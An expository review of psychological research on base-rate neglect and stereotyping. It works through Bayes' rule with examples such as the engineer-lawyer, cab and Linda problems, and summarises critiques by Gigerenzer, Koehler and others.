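# Base-rate neglect and stereotyping: experiments on statistical judgments about groups, and methods for improving them

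## How group statistics bear on a judgment about one person

Base-rate neglect is the tendency to give too little weight to how common a category is when judging whether a particular person or thing belongs to it. Stereotyping, in the neutral sense that many psychologists use, is applying beliefs about a group to one of its members. Psychologists have mostly studied the two separately, and their conclusions seem to contradict each other. David Funder (1996) noted in *Base rates, stereotypes, and judgmental accuracy* that researchers who study base rates conclude that people make too little use of their beliefs about categories, while researchers who study stereotypes conclude that people use them too much.

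Funder traced the disagreement to what each group of researchers assumed at the start. Stereotyping researchers assumed that a stereotype is an incorrect belief, so any influence it had on a judgment was by definition too much. Base-rate researchers started from probability theory. They typically stated the base rate in the problem (for example, that a man comes from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers) and treated it as true, so failing to use it fully could only make the answer worse. Funder advised using a belief about a group when it is accurate and ignoring it when it is not. Finding out which beliefs are accurate requires research on particular groups, because experiments on reasoning cannot show this. He pointed to a 1994 article by Swim that compared popular beliefs about men and women with the pooled results of studies of sex differences.

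The advice is sound but incomplete, because people can hold an accurate belief and still give it the wrong weight in a judgment. The correct weight can be calculated.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

A base rate is how common a category or trait is in the relevant population, before anything is known about the individual. Individuating information consists of facts about the particular person, such as a description or an observed act, as opposed to the groups the person belongs to. Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that governs how evidence should change a belief, combines the two. Its simplest form uses odds:

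posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds compare the probabilities of two hypotheses before the evidence is taken into account. If a room holds 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, the prior odds that a random occupant is an engineer are 30 to 70. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. A description that fits 60% of engineers and 20% of lawyers has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of "engineer". Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 90 to 70, which is a probability of 90 / (90 + 70), or about 56%. Kahneman and Tversky (1973) used this form of Bayes' rule in *On the Psychology of Prediction* to work out how people should answer in their experiments with engineers and lawyers.

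Suppose a researcher picks one person at random from a sample of 995 nurses and 5 doctors, and describes him as well spoken, prosperous and absorbed in his career. The prior odds that he is a doctor are 5 to 995. If the description is 20 times as probable for a doctor as for a nurse, the odds become 100 to 995, which is a probability of about 9%.

Counting people gives the same answer and shows why the rule holds. Suppose the description fits four of the five doctors (80%) and about 40 of the nurses (4%). Then it fits about 44 people in the sample, and only 4 of them are doctors. The description is good evidence, because it raises the chance of "doctor" from 0.5% to 9%. But there are so many nurses that those who fit the description still outnumber the doctors who fit it by ten to one. The likelihood ratio would have to exceed 199 before "doctor" became the better guess. Someone who ignored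 the base rate would take the odds to be 20 to 1 in favor of "doctor" and put the probability at 95%.

The second example concerns two hospital colleagues, a man and a woman. One of them is a doctor and the other a nurse, but nobody has said who has which job. *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others* (Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji, 2018) reports several experiments on this situation. Suppose the prior odds are 2:1 that the man is the doctor, because more doctors are men, and one of the two then does something four times as probable for a doctor as for a nurse. If the man did it, the odds that he is the doctor rise from 2:1 to 8:1, or 89%. If the woman did it, the odds that she is the doctor rise from 1:2 to 2:1, or 67%. The probability is 22 percentage points higher for the man, even though the act and its likelihood ratio are the same.

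Stronger evidence shrinks the gap between the two probabilities. With a likelihood ratio of 100, the odds are 200 to 1 for the man and 50 to 1 for the woman, or probabilities of 99.5% and 98%.

| Case | Prior odds for "doctor" | Likelihood ratio | Probability by Bayes' rule | Probability if the base rate is ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Described person, 995 nurses and 5 doctors | 5 to 995 | 20 | 9% | 95% |
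| Man, moderately telling act | 2 to 1 | 4 | 89% | 80% |
| Woman, moderately telling act | 1 to 2 | 4 | 67% | 80% |
| Man, highly telling act | 2 to 1 | 100 | 99.5% | 99% |
| Woman, highly telling act | 1 to 2 | 100 | 98% | 99% |

The man's odds are four times the woman's in both pairs of rows, however strong the evidence, but this matters less when both probabilities are near 100%. Only conclusive evidence removes the difference completely, which is what Kahneman and Tversky meant when they wrote that statistical theory lets a judge ignore the base rate only if the judge expects to be infallible. Even performing surgery is not conclusive evidence that someone is a doctor, since nurses perform some minor operations, such as cutting out skin cancers. Some of Cao and colleagues' participants nevertheless thought it was conclusive, and for anyone who believes that, the sex of the person operating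 should make no difference.

### Two roles for a stereotype

Both examples involve a stereotype, which here means a belief, true or false, about how common a trait is in a group or what the group's typical member is like. The stereotype plays a different role in each example.

With the 1,000 nurses and doctors, the stereotype is that doctors are prosperous, well spoken and devoted to their careers. The judge uses it to assess how well the description fits each profession, so it supplies the likelihood ratio. The base rate comes from the stated numbers. Relying too much on the stereotype means judging by fit alone and ignoring how few doctors there are. With the two colleagues, the stereotype is the belief that doctors are more often men. It supplies the prior odds, and the act is the individuating information. Here relying on the stereotype *is* using a base rate, and someone who neglected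 base rates would give the man and the woman the same 80%.

So "relying on a stereotype" can mean two different things, and the same habit can increase one while reducing the other. A person who always gave prior odds too little weight would seem quick to stereotype in the sample of nurses but careful to treat groups equally in the hospital. This ambiguity may explain some of the contradiction that Funder described.

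*Testing Impression Formation from a Bayesian Perspective* (Solanki, 2024) describes a typical impression-formation study. Participants learn that Tom, a German, is sometimes late, often misses deadlines and procrastinates, and then rate how industrious he is. The more industrious they rate him, the more researchers take them to have used the stereotype of Germans. In this design, the belief about Germans is the prior and Tom's conduct is the evidence. If participants give the group too much weight, the finding conflicts with the claim that people neglect base rates.

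It is hard to establish whether people rely too heavily on group membership. If participants rate a German and an Italian with the same record differently, the group influenced them, but Bayes' rule usually calls for some influence. To show that the influence was excessive, a researcher needs to know the participants' prior odds and how strong they thought the evidence was (their likelihood ratio). Cao and colleagues asked for both. Before learning what either person had done, their participants on average put a man's chance of being the doctor at 68.7% and a woman's at 29.6%. The median likelihood ratio they gave for performing surgery was 1.98 for a man and 2.65 for a woman, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Equal final judgments could have been correct if participants had thought surgery was much stronger evidence for a woman than for a man. With prior odds of 2 to 1 for the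 man and 1 to 2 for the woman, her likelihood ratio would have to be four times his.

Base rates and individuating information can also switch roles. McCauley (1996), in *First things first*, argued that for a Bayesian the only difference between them is which comes first. Suppose a clinic has as many doctors as nurses, and men are two thirds of the doctors and one third of the nurses. The odds that a random employee is a doctor are 1 to 1. Learning that the employee is a man doubles those odds. Learning that he did something four times as probable for a doctor as for a nurse, regardless of sex, multiplies them by four. The result is 8 to 1 in either order, and the employee's sex is evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2. Solanki makes the same point about impressions in general. Under Bayes' rule, a fact about a group or a fact about a person can be either the prior or the new evidence.

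The distinction is still useful in the laboratory. An experimenter who fixes the order and states the numbers has made one piece of information the base rate, and can then test whether people give it enough weight. Outside the laboratory nobody fixes the order, and a person belongs to many groups at once. Gigerenzer, in *Why do frequency formats improve Bayesian reasoning?*, recalls driving to an HIV test that he needed for an American green card and wondering which population's infection rate applied to him, since he belonged to several with different rates. Mandel (2014), in *The psychology of Bayesian reasoning*, argues that a prior should reflect everything the person knew before the test. A woman of forty with several known risk factors for breast cancer would underestimate her danger if she used the rate for all women of forty as her prior. A published base rate is at best a starting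 point, so giving it little weight is an error only when the judge has no better-informed prior. That condition holds by design in the textbook problems but fails in many everyday judgments.

### The inverse fallacy

The inverse fallacy is another mistake, and it is easy to confuse with base-rate neglect. It is the error of mixing up the share of a group that has a trait with the share of people with the trait who belong to the group.

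Suppose a country of ten million people has 100 champion runners, and 80 of them come from one region with a million inhabitants. Then 80% of the champions come from that region, but only 0.008% of the region's people (80 in a million) are champions. Someone who infers from "most champions come from there" that "people from there are mostly great runners" has confused these two percentages, which differ by a factor of 10,000.

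The regions still differ. The other nine million people include 20 champions, about 0.0002% of them, so a random inhabitant of the running region is 36 times more likely to be a champion than someone from elsewhere. This comparison would help a talent scout decide where to open an office, but it is almost useless for judging whether a particular stranger from the region can run, because a very small probability multiplied by 36 is still very small.

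Base rates connect the two percentages. The share of the region's people who are champions equals the share of champions who come from the region (80%), multiplied by the proportion of champions in the country (1 in 100,000) and divided by the proportion of the country's people who live in the region (1 in 10). Leaving out the base rates is one way a correct fact about a group can lead to a false belief about its members.

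The inverse fallacy and base-rate neglect often push an answer in the same direction, which makes them hard to tell apart. Mandel separates them with a well-known medical problem about the chance that a woman with a positive screening test has breast cancer. One percent of women of forty who attend routine screening have the disease, and the test is positive for 80% of women with it and 9.6% of women without it. Bayes' rule gives 7.8%. Ignoring the base rate while still comparing the two test figures gives 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.096), or about 89%. Committing the inverse fallacy gives 80%, because it mistakes the chance of a positive test given cancer for the chance of cancer given a positive test. Most of the physicians who answered a version of this problem said 70 to 80%, which fits the inverse fallacy better. Mandel also notes that the fallacy can explain errors in tasks where the rival hypotheses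 have equal base rates, since ignoring the base rates would not change the answer in those tasks.

If the description fits 80% of the doctors in the sample and 4% of the nurses, the correct probability that the person is a doctor is 9%. Ignoring the base rate gives 95%, and the inverse fallacy gives 80%. Both mistakes lead to the answer "doctor" when a researcher asks only whether the person is more likely a nurse or a doctor, so the researcher cannot tell which one was made.

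### Four views of the relation

Psychologists have proposed four main accounts of how base-rate neglect and stereotyping are connected. The first, from Kahneman and Tversky, is that people judge who someone is by how much the person resembles a category's typical member, so a vivid stereotype leads them to neglect base rates. Koehler (1996), in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, replied that psychologists had been "oversold" on the fallacy, and those who share his doubts hold that whether people neglect or use base rates depends on how the experimenter sets the task. A third group of researchers treats stereotypes as base rates, measures them as probabilities, and concludes that people who apply them are often roughly following Bayes' rule. The fourth account is that people exaggerate real differences between groups, or see differences that are absent from the cases they have met, so even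 a correct calculation from these beliefs gives a wrong answer.

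## The view that people judge by resemblance and neglect base rates

In the 1960s, most psychologists who studied judgment thought people had good statistical intuitions. Peterson and Beach reviewed more than 160 experiments in 1967 and concluded that probability theory was a good starting point for describing how people draw inferences. Lejarraga and Hertwig point out that this opinion was overturned in only seven years. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under uncertainty*, argued that people rely instead on a few heuristics, mental shortcuts that turn a hard question about probability into an easier one. These shortcuts are usually useful, but they sometimes lead to large and predictable errors.

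The representativeness heuristic is the shortcut that matters most for stereotyping. People who use it judge how likely someone is to belong to a category by how closely that person resembles its typical member. Tversky and Kahneman gave the example of Steve, whose former neighbour describes him as shy, helpful, tidy, fond of order and detail, and not much interested in people. People guessing whether Steve is a farmer, salesman, pilot, librarian or doctor will probably compare him with their image of each and find that "librarian" fits best. But farmers greatly outnumber librarians, which should count in favour of "farmer". The number of farmers doesn't affect how much Steve resembles one, so people who judge probability by resemblance leave out the base rate without deciding to.

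Resemblance is often a fair guide, because common things tend to be typical things. The two come apart when a trait sets a group off from other people but is still rare within it. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, asked 105 people which was more representative of a Hollywood actress, being divorced more than four times or voting Democratic, and 65% chose the divorces. They asked another 102 people which group of actresses was larger, and 83% chose the Democratic voters. People evidently knew which trait was more common, but the rarer one seemed more typical. (Economists later built a formal model of stereotypes on this observation.)

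### Tom W.

The main evidence comes from experiments that Kahneman and Tversky published in 1973. One used a short description of Tom W., an imaginary graduate student. It said he was very intelligent but not truly creative, liked tidy systems, was keen to be competent, and had little sympathy for other people. His writing was dull, with corny puns and flashes of science fiction.

One group of 69 people, who never saw the sketch, estimated what percentage of first-year graduate students in the United States were in each of nine fields. A second group of 65 read the sketch and ranked the fields by how similar Tom was to the typical student in each. A third group, 114 graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. They also learned that a psychologist had written the sketch while Tom was still at school, using projective tests. These tests infer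 personality from a person's responses to ambiguous material such as inkblots.

Here are the average answers for five of the nine fields. A rank of 1 means most similar or most likely.

| Field | Estimated share of students | Similarity rank | Likelihood rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 7% | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Engineering | 9% | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Library science | 3% | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Humanities and education | 20% | 7.2 | 7.6 |
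| Social science and social work | 17% | 8.2 | 8.0 |

Across all nine fields, judged likelihood correlated almost perfectly with similarity (.97). Its correlation with the estimated base rates was −.65, so the psychology students tended to rate the larger fields as less likely. More than 95% of them thought Tom was more likely to be in computer science than in humanities or education, although the odds based on the estimated base rates were about 3 to 1 the other way.

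That ranking could be correct. If the sketch were more than three times as probable for a computer scientist as for a student of humanities or education, Bayes' rule would favour computer science too. Kahneman and Tversky therefore asked the psychology students how often someone could pick the right field from projective tests. The median answer was 23%. By the base-rate group's estimates, someone who always guessed "humanities and education" would be right 20% of the time. The students thought this kind of evidence was weak, yet they ranked the fields as if only the sketch mattered.

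The correlation of −.65 shows that people relied on resemblance over frequency when the experimenters set the two against each other. It does not show that people are biased against common categories, because Kahneman and Tversky deliberately wrote the sketch to fit the less popular fields, as Kahneman (2002) explained in *Maps of Bounded Rationality*. A sketch of a typical humanities student would probably have produced a positive correlation.

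A follow-up study with five sketches of ninth-grade boys supports this reading. The correlation between judged likelihood and base rate ranged from −.35 to .62, depending on whether the field that best fitted a boy was small or large. Kahneman and Tversky told one group that predictions from such sketches were right about 55% of the time, and told a second group about 27%. People in the second group were less confident in their first choices (56% on average, against 70%), so they had taken in the warning. Under Bayes' rule, they should also have moved their rankings towards the base rates, because weak evidence should shift a prior less than strong evidence. But the average correlation between a person's rankings and the base rates was .16 in the second group and .13 in the first, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

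The participants also ranked the fields for a student called Don, about whom they knew nothing, and these rankings had a correlation of .74 with the base rates. They knew roughly how large the fields were and could use that knowledge, but they stopped using it when given just a few sentences about a person.

The participants may have taken "likely" to mean "fitting". Kahneman thought this improbable, since educated people do not normally treat probability and similarity as the same concept. He proposed that when people are asked about probability, they immediately form an impression of similarity, which seems relevant, and give it as their answer without noticing the switch. He called this attribute substitution. The Tom W. results are consistent with his proposal, but a correlation of .97 would also appear if participants had misunderstood the question. A better test would ask for a numerical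 probability and vary the base rate while keeping the description the same.

### Engineers and lawyers

Kahneman and Tversky ran that test in the same paper. They told participants that psychologists had interviewed 100 successful professionals and written a short description of each. They told 85 participants that the group consisted of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and another 86 that it consisted of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then read the same five descriptions, supposedly drawn at random. Half the participants judged the probability that each man was an engineer and half the probability that he was a lawyer, which made no difference to the results. One of the five was Jack, a conservative and careful father of four who ignores politics and spends his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

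Nobody knows the true likelihood ratio for Jack's description, so nobody can say what the right answer is in either group. The strength of the design is that this does not matter. Write *R* for the likelihood ratio. The posterior odds that Jack is an engineer are (30/70) × *R* in the group with few engineers and (70/30) × *R* in the group with many. Dividing the second expression by the first removes *R*:

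(70/30) ÷ (30/70) = 5.44

The odds that Jack is an engineer should be 5.44 times as high when engineers are the majority, whatever his description contains. Suppose the description is four times as probable for an engineer as for a lawyer. With 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, the odds are 30 × 4 to 70, or 120 to 70, which is a probability of 63%. With 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, the odds are 70 × 4 to 30, or 280 to 30, which is a probability of 90%. The two groups should therefore differ by 27 percentage points.

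Averaged over the five descriptions, the probability of "engineer" was 50% in the group with few engineers and 55% in the group with many. The difference was statistically significant, so the base rate had some influence, but far too little. A person who gives a description 50% when there are 30 engineers should give it about 84% when there are 70. Going from 50% to 55% multiplies the odds by only about 1.2.

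The instructions may have made the descriptions seem better evidence than they were. Participants read that a panel of experts had judged the same descriptions very accurately, and that they themselves would earn a bonus for coming close to the experts' answers. This might have justified more extreme probabilities in both groups, but not nearly the same middling probability in both, because the factor of 5.44 applies however strong the evidence is.

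People used the base rate when they had no description of the man, but set it aside when they had an uninformative one. When the question concerned a man chosen at random, with no description, the median answers were exactly right, at 30% in one group and 70% in the other. Kahneman and Tversky also included a sketch of "Dick", a married man of thirty with no children, who was able, motivated, promising and well liked. They wrote it to give no hint of his profession, so its likelihood ratio should be about 1 and the answers should again have been 30% and 70%. Instead, the median was 50% in both groups, which is what people would answer if they judged by resemblance, since Dick sounds as much like an engineer as like a lawyer.

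The result for Dick is less dependable than the original paper suggests. In *Evidential Impact of Base Rates*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) acknowledged that Ginosar and Trope, under apparently similar conditions, had found people relying *only* on the base rate when a description was uninformative. In most other studies, the uninformative description weakened the influence of the base rate but did not eliminate it. Kahneman and Tversky had themselves expected very extreme base rates to have some influence even when the stereotypes were clear. They also expected people to use base rates for outcomes without a stereotype, such as winning a fellowship, where people imagine a cut-off on a scale of ability and use the percentage of winners to place it. Researchers have since changed the engineer-lawyer task in ways that lead people to use the base rate, and Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank wrote that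 the central question had become when and why people neglect base rates, rather than whether they do.

A large modern replication of the 1973 experiments would help to settle how big the original effects are. Chan and Feldman (2024), in *Representativeness heuristic in intuitive predictions*, planned one with 1,309 Americans, covering seven studies from the 1973 paper. It is a registered report, meaning that reviewers assess the methods before the researchers collect any data. The results section of the 2024 manuscript uses randomly generated answers to show what the finished article would look like, and Chan and Feldman do not appear to have published real results since. The 1973 findings therefore still rest on the original samples and on later variants of the tasks. The heuristic in general does have support from a replication. A preregistered experiment with 623 people repeated nine problems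 from an earlier paper by Kahneman and Tversky, on topics such as sample size, and reproduced the original result in eight.

### The cab problem and causal base rates

Tversky and Kahneman pointed out in 1981 that people also neglect base rates in problems that contain no stereotypes, so resemblance to a stereotype cannot be the only cause. They cited a question that Casscells and colleagues had put to 60 doctors and students at Harvard Medical School. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test for it wrongly gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. What is the chance that someone with a positive result has the disease? If the test detects every real case, there will be about one true positive and 50 false ones among 1,000 people, so the answer is about 2%. Only 11 of the 60 gave that answer, and almost half said 95%.

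Tversky and Kahneman used the example of a hit-and-run accident at night. Of the cabs in the city, 85% are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says that the cab was Blue, and tests show that the witness identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time in such conditions. The prior odds that the cab was Blue are 15 to 85 and the likelihood ratio is 80 to 20, so the posterior odds are 12 to 17, a probability of 41%. If the witness saw 100 cabs in the same proportions as the city's, the witness would correctly call 12 of the 15 Blue cabs "Blue" but would also call 17 of the 85 Green cabs "Blue", so 17 of the 29 reports of a Blue cab would be wrong.

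The typical answer is 80%. Almost everyone gives the correct answer of 15% when the problem leaves out the witness, so people again use the base rate only when they have nothing else. However, the 80% answer could also come from the inverse fallacy, which gives the same number here.

Tversky and Kahneman then changed one sentence so that the two companies were about the same size, but Green cabs were involved in 85% of the accidents. The prior odds for a cab in an accident were still 15 to 85, and the correct answer was still 41%, but the median answer dropped to 60%. Individual answers varied widely and the median was still too high, but people were no longer disregarding the statistic.

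Their explanation was that the new statistic suggests a cause. If two companies of equal size have very different accident records, the drivers of one are presumably more reckless or less competent, which is a reason to suspect any particular Green cab. The number of Green cabs in a city gives no such reason, because a cab does not become more dangerous when its company buys more cabs. Tversky and Kahneman called the accident figure a causal base rate and the fleet figure an incidental one.

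The causal version leads people to turn a number into a belief about what one company's drivers are like. Such a belief is a stereotype, and Kahneman later called this kind a causal stereotype. So even on the view that stereotypes lead people to neglect base rates, people do use a base rate once they can turn it into a stereotype. This brings their answer closer to the correct one, but the stereotype can easily go further than the evidence, as it did with the region of champion runners. If 85 of the Green company's 1,000 drivers have an accident in a year, for example, more than 90% of them have none.

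Ajzen had found similar differences in 1977, in experiments that Tversky and Kahneman describe. Participants read about a student's academic ability and judged the probability that the student had passed an exam. Some learned that 75% of the class had passed, or that 75% had failed, which suggests that the exam was easy or hard. Others learned that a researcher had deliberately picked a sample in which 75% had passed or failed, which gives no information about the exam's difficulty. Moving from a high failure rate to a high pass rate raised the judged probability by 34 percentage points when the figure described the class, but by only 12 when it described the researcher's sample. In a second experiment, participants judged which of two courses a student would choose. They gave a course a 65% probability if most students had taken it and 36% if few had. Figures from a sample that a professor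 had selected made almost no difference.

But the distinction between causal and incidental base rates is hard to apply in advance. In a study by Nisbett and Borgida, participants learned that few people in an earlier experiment had gone to help a stranger in distress, and then watched a short filmed interview with someone who had taken part in it. The low rate of helping did not affect their predictions of what that person had done. This problem has the same form as Ajzen's exam, where participants did use the base rate. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that a high failure rate makes people think the exam was hard, whereas a low rate of helping makes them think the experimenters had found an unusually callous group. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the results. More persuasively, they reported that in several later studies people made more use of the base rate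 once the experimenters stressed that the sample was typical. The evidence from the cab problem is less secure, because at least one later experiment compared its two versions and found no difference between the answers.

### The Linda problem

The experiments described so far all require an argument about how much weight a base rate deserves. Tversky and Kahneman's best-known problem avoids the issue by using a rule that holds whatever the base rates are. The probability that two things are both true can never be higher than the probability that one of them is true:

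P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so there cannot be more feminist bank tellers than bank tellers. Ranking the combination as more probable than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy.

Tversky and Kahneman described a woman named Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They listed eight things that she might be doing now, including "bank teller" and "bank teller and active in the feminist movement". When 88 students ranked the list by how closely Linda resembled the typical member of each class, 85% ranked active feminists above feminist bank tellers, and feminist bank tellers above bank tellers. This is sensible as a judgment of resemblance. But when other people ranked the same list by probability, 89% put "feminist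 bank teller" above "bank teller". According to Kahneman, the average rankings of the whole list by resemblance and by probability had a correlation of .99.

Adding a fitting detail makes a description more like Linda but less probable, so the problem separates judgments of resemblance from judgments of probability more clearly than the Tom W. problem did. Statistical training helped little when the two critical items were mixed in with the others, and doctoral students in decision science also made the error. Training helped a great deal when the problem contained only those two items. Kahneman took this to mean that the students knew the rule, but that nothing in the longer list reminded them to apply it.

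Critics replied that the question's wording might explain the apparent error. Ralph Hertwig, a psychologist, argued that people may take "bank tellers and feminists" to mean everyone who is either one or the other, as in "we invited friends and colleagues", which would make the larger estimate correct. He and Kahneman tested the idea together in 2001, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and got mixed results. In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (2021), Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the test with 1,032 people. Each participant answered only one version of the question "Of 100 people like Linda, how many are …?", and one version used the clearer phrase "bank tellers and are feminists". Participants also answered a question about James, a rebellious child of artists who dropped out of college and went to Asia to learn crafts. The average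 estimates were as follows:

| Category | Linda (feminist, bank teller) | James (artist, Republican) |
|---|---|---|
| The category that fits | 58.4 | 36.2 |
| The category that does not fit | 9.9 | 18.4 |
| Both, joined by "and" | 18.8 | 15.2 |
| Both, joined by "and are" | 19.6 | 15.6 |

For Linda, the average estimate for the combination was about twice as high as for bank tellers alone, a difference of about half a standard deviation. The clearer phrase made no difference. The size of the estimates also counts against Hertwig's explanation. Anyone who read "bank tellers and feminists" as including all feminists should have given a number at least as high as for feminists alone. The average estimate was 58 for feminists alone but below 20 for the combination.

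The conjunction effect did not appear for James. Estimates for Republican artists were slightly lower than for Republicans, as logic requires. Chandrashekar and colleagues suggested that James did not fit the image of an artist as well as Linda fitted the image of a feminist, and the estimates of 36 and 58 are consistent with this. If resemblance produces the error, a weaker resemblance should produce less of it. But they proposed this explanation after seeing the data, and a single pair of characters cannot show how strong a resemblance has to be to produce the error.

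Another result is harder to explain by resemblance. Chandrashekar and colleagues also asked participants what percentage of people in the United States belonged to each category. The average estimate was 8.6% for bank tellers and 11.0% for feminist bank tellers. The question was about the whole population, so participants had no individual to compare with a stereotype. The error did not appear when the question was about women only or men only. Some conjunction errors therefore seem to have causes other than resemblance. Similarly, the doctors' answers about the rare disease show that people can neglect a base rate when no stereotype is involved.

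## The view that neglect depends on how the task is set

A base rate describes a population, so it applies to one person only if that person was drawn from the population more or less at random. Suppose someone at a dean's birthday party tries to guess the profession of a fifty-year-old man. The share of each profession among the country's men is a poor guide, because the dean did not choose the guests at random. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, used this example to argue that people rarely meet problems like the ones psychologists set them. They also described a German television programme on which experts guessed a guest's job. The guests were not a random sample, so the experts were better off expecting rare jobs than common ones.

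Kahneman and Tversky told their participants that the descriptions of engineers and lawyers came from a random draw, but they had written the descriptions themselves, most of them to fit one profession or the other. A participant who noticed how neatly Jack matched the image of an engineer had some reason to doubt the draw, and therefore to disregard the 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. The experimenters did not ask whether anyone doubted the draw.

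### Letting people draw the descriptions

Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank removed the doubt by letting participants draw the descriptions themselves. Half of their 97 students at the University of Constance read Kahneman and Tversky's instructions. The other half saw ten sheets of paper, three marked E for engineer and the rest L for lawyer (in a second group, seven were marked E). The experimenter folded the sheets and shook them in an urn. The student then drew one and read the description on it without seeing the letter.

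Each student did this six times, with a new urn each time. Unknown to the students, every sheet in an urn carried the same description, so everyone judged the same six men. Friends of real engineers and lawyers had written four of the descriptions, and the other two were the description of Jack and the uninformative description of Dick.

| How students learned of the sampling | Average answer, 30% engineers | Average answer, 70% engineers | Difference | Difference by Bayes' rule |
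|---|---|---|---|---|
| They read about it | 46.8% | 56.6% | 9.8 points | 28.2 points |
| They drew the sheets | 43.9% | 61.2% | 17.3 points | 27.4 points |

The experimenters calculated the last column by taking each answer from the group with 70% engineers and working out what the same student should have said with 30%. By this measure, students who only read about the sampling went 35% of the way from ignoring the base rate to following Bayes' rule, and students who drew the sheets went 63% of the way. The change was largest for Dick, for whom the difference between the groups rose from 1 point to 18.

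The experiment also suggests why earlier studies disagreed about Dick. Students who only read about the sampling seemed to use the base rate for him if his description came first, but not if they had already judged someone more typical of a profession. Kahneman and Tversky gave each person five descriptions, so Dick would usually have come later, whereas Ginosar and Trope gave only one. But this explanation is based on four students in each group who saw Dick first, and the pattern was not statistically significant.

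Even the students who only read about the sampling showed a base-rate effect twice the 5 points found in 1973. Gigerenzer and colleagues attributed this to their more realistic descriptions. If a description fits 70% of engineers and 40% of lawyers, changing the share of engineers from 30% to 70% should raise the answer from 43% to 80%. If it fits 95% of engineers and 3% of lawyers, the answer should rise only from 93% to 99%, so even proper use of the base rate would have little visible effect. This is a fair criticism of averaging over strongly stereotypical descriptions. But it cannot explain the original result with Dick, because a median answer of 50% leaves plenty of room to move in either direction.

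Afterwards the students explained how they reached their answers. About 41% of each group said they first compared the man with their image of each profession and considered the base rate only if that comparison did not settle the matter. Another 26% of those who read about the sampling, and 14% of those who drew the sheets, said they used resemblance alone. So more than half of those who drew the sheets still began with resemblance.

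### The football problem

For their second experiment, Gigerenzer and colleagues chose a subject in which people often revise probabilities. Participants learned how many games a German football team had won in a 34-game season, and the half-time score of one randomly chosen game. They judged the probability that the team had won that game. The number of wins (7, 10, 15 or 19) was the base rate, and the evidence was whether the team was level, one goal ahead or one goal behind at half-time.

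The median answers of 48 students who saw all twelve combinations closely matched Bayes' rule with a likelihood ratio of 2 for a one-goal lead. For a team with 10 wins, the prior odds are 10 to 24. A one-goal lead doubles the prior odds to 20 to 24, or 45%, and being a goal behind halves them to 5 to 24, or 17%. Nobody ignored the base rate, and only one student ignored the half-time score. Another 144 students, who each saw only one base rate, gave similar answers.

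The experimenters chose the likelihood ratio of 2 to fit the answers, so the match shows that the students gave the base rate its proper weight, but not that they judged the half-time score correctly. Results from the 1985–86 season show that they gave the score too little weight, whereas the usual criticism is that people give such evidence too much. A one-goal lead was about three times as common in games that a team won as in games it did not win, and a one-goal deficit was more than four times as common in games it did not win. With those ratios, the team with 10 wins should have a 56% chance of winning when ahead and 9% when behind.

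The football result is strong evidence against the idea that people cannot combine a base rate with other evidence, but weaker evidence against Kahneman and Tversky's own account. They had already found that people use a base rate when it suggests a cause, as the Green cab company's accident record does. A team's number of wins is similar, because it shows how good the team is.

### Koehler's review and the choice of a population

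Koehler reviewed the literature in 1996, including the studies of engineers and lawyers, and concluded that people almost always use base rates to some degree. People use base rates more when they have learned them from experience, when they can think of them as frequencies, and when the base rate is reliable and more informative than the description. He also objected to calling every departure from Bayes' rule an error, because experimenters often had not checked whether the rule's assumptions held or what the participants were trying to achieve. In some settings a person can safely ignore the base rate because other available information already points to the same answer.

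Evidence is mixed on whether experience prevents base-rate neglect. Laming (2007), in *Ordinary people do not ignore base rates*, pointed to gambling and to experiments in which some stimuli appear more often than others. People in these situations adjust automatically when the frequencies change, and he concluded that neglect occurs only in mental arithmetic exercises. But Gluck and Bower found neglect even after participants had diagnosed 250 patients from four symptoms, learning after each one whether the patient had a common disease (75% of cases) or a rare one (25%). When participants then estimated how often patients with each symptom had the rare disease, they answered as if the two diseases were equally common. People can evidently adjust their behavior to a frequency but still ignore it when they estimate a probability.

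Koehler's other main argument is that base rates in real life are often ambiguous, unreliable or unstable. Part of the difficulty is the reference-class problem, which is how to choose among the populations a person belongs to. Gigerenzer faced it on the way to his HIV test. He knew that about 0.02% of German men had the virus, that the test detected 99% of infections, and that it gave a false positive for 0.5% of uninfected men. Among 10,000 men, about 2 would be infected and test positive, and about 50 uninfected men would also test positive, so a positive result would mean a 4% chance of infection. If he also belonged to a smaller group in which 0.1% had the virus, then among 10,000 people in that group, about 10 would be infected and test positive and about 50 others would test positive, which makes the chance about 17%. Both calculations apply Bayes' rule correctly, so he would need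 some other reason to prefer one group to the other.

A smaller group usually resembles the person more closely, but its rate is less certain because there are fewer data on it. In *Fallacy and controversy about base rates*, the philosopher Isaac Levi (1996) thought that Koehler had paid too little attention to how the closeness of the resemblance and the certainty of the rate interact. He also distinguished between requiring people to set their probability equal to a base rate and merely permitting it, and suggested that a person may sometimes have no single definite probability. Connolly (1996) went further in *Are base rates a natural category of information?*, arguing that it may make no sense to speak of a fallacy outside experiments that label one fact as the base rate.

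These arguments do less to excuse the answers to the engineer-lawyer problem, which offers only one population.

### What participants assume about the experimenter

Participants also have to work out what the experimenter wants. In ordinary conversation, people expect a speaker to be truthful, clear and relevant, and to say as much as the listener needs. The philosopher Paul Grice set out these expectations as maxims of conversation. An experimenter who describes Jack therefore seems to imply that the description matters. Kahneman and Tversky (1982) had themselves granted that an answer can appear to break a rule without being an error of judgment.

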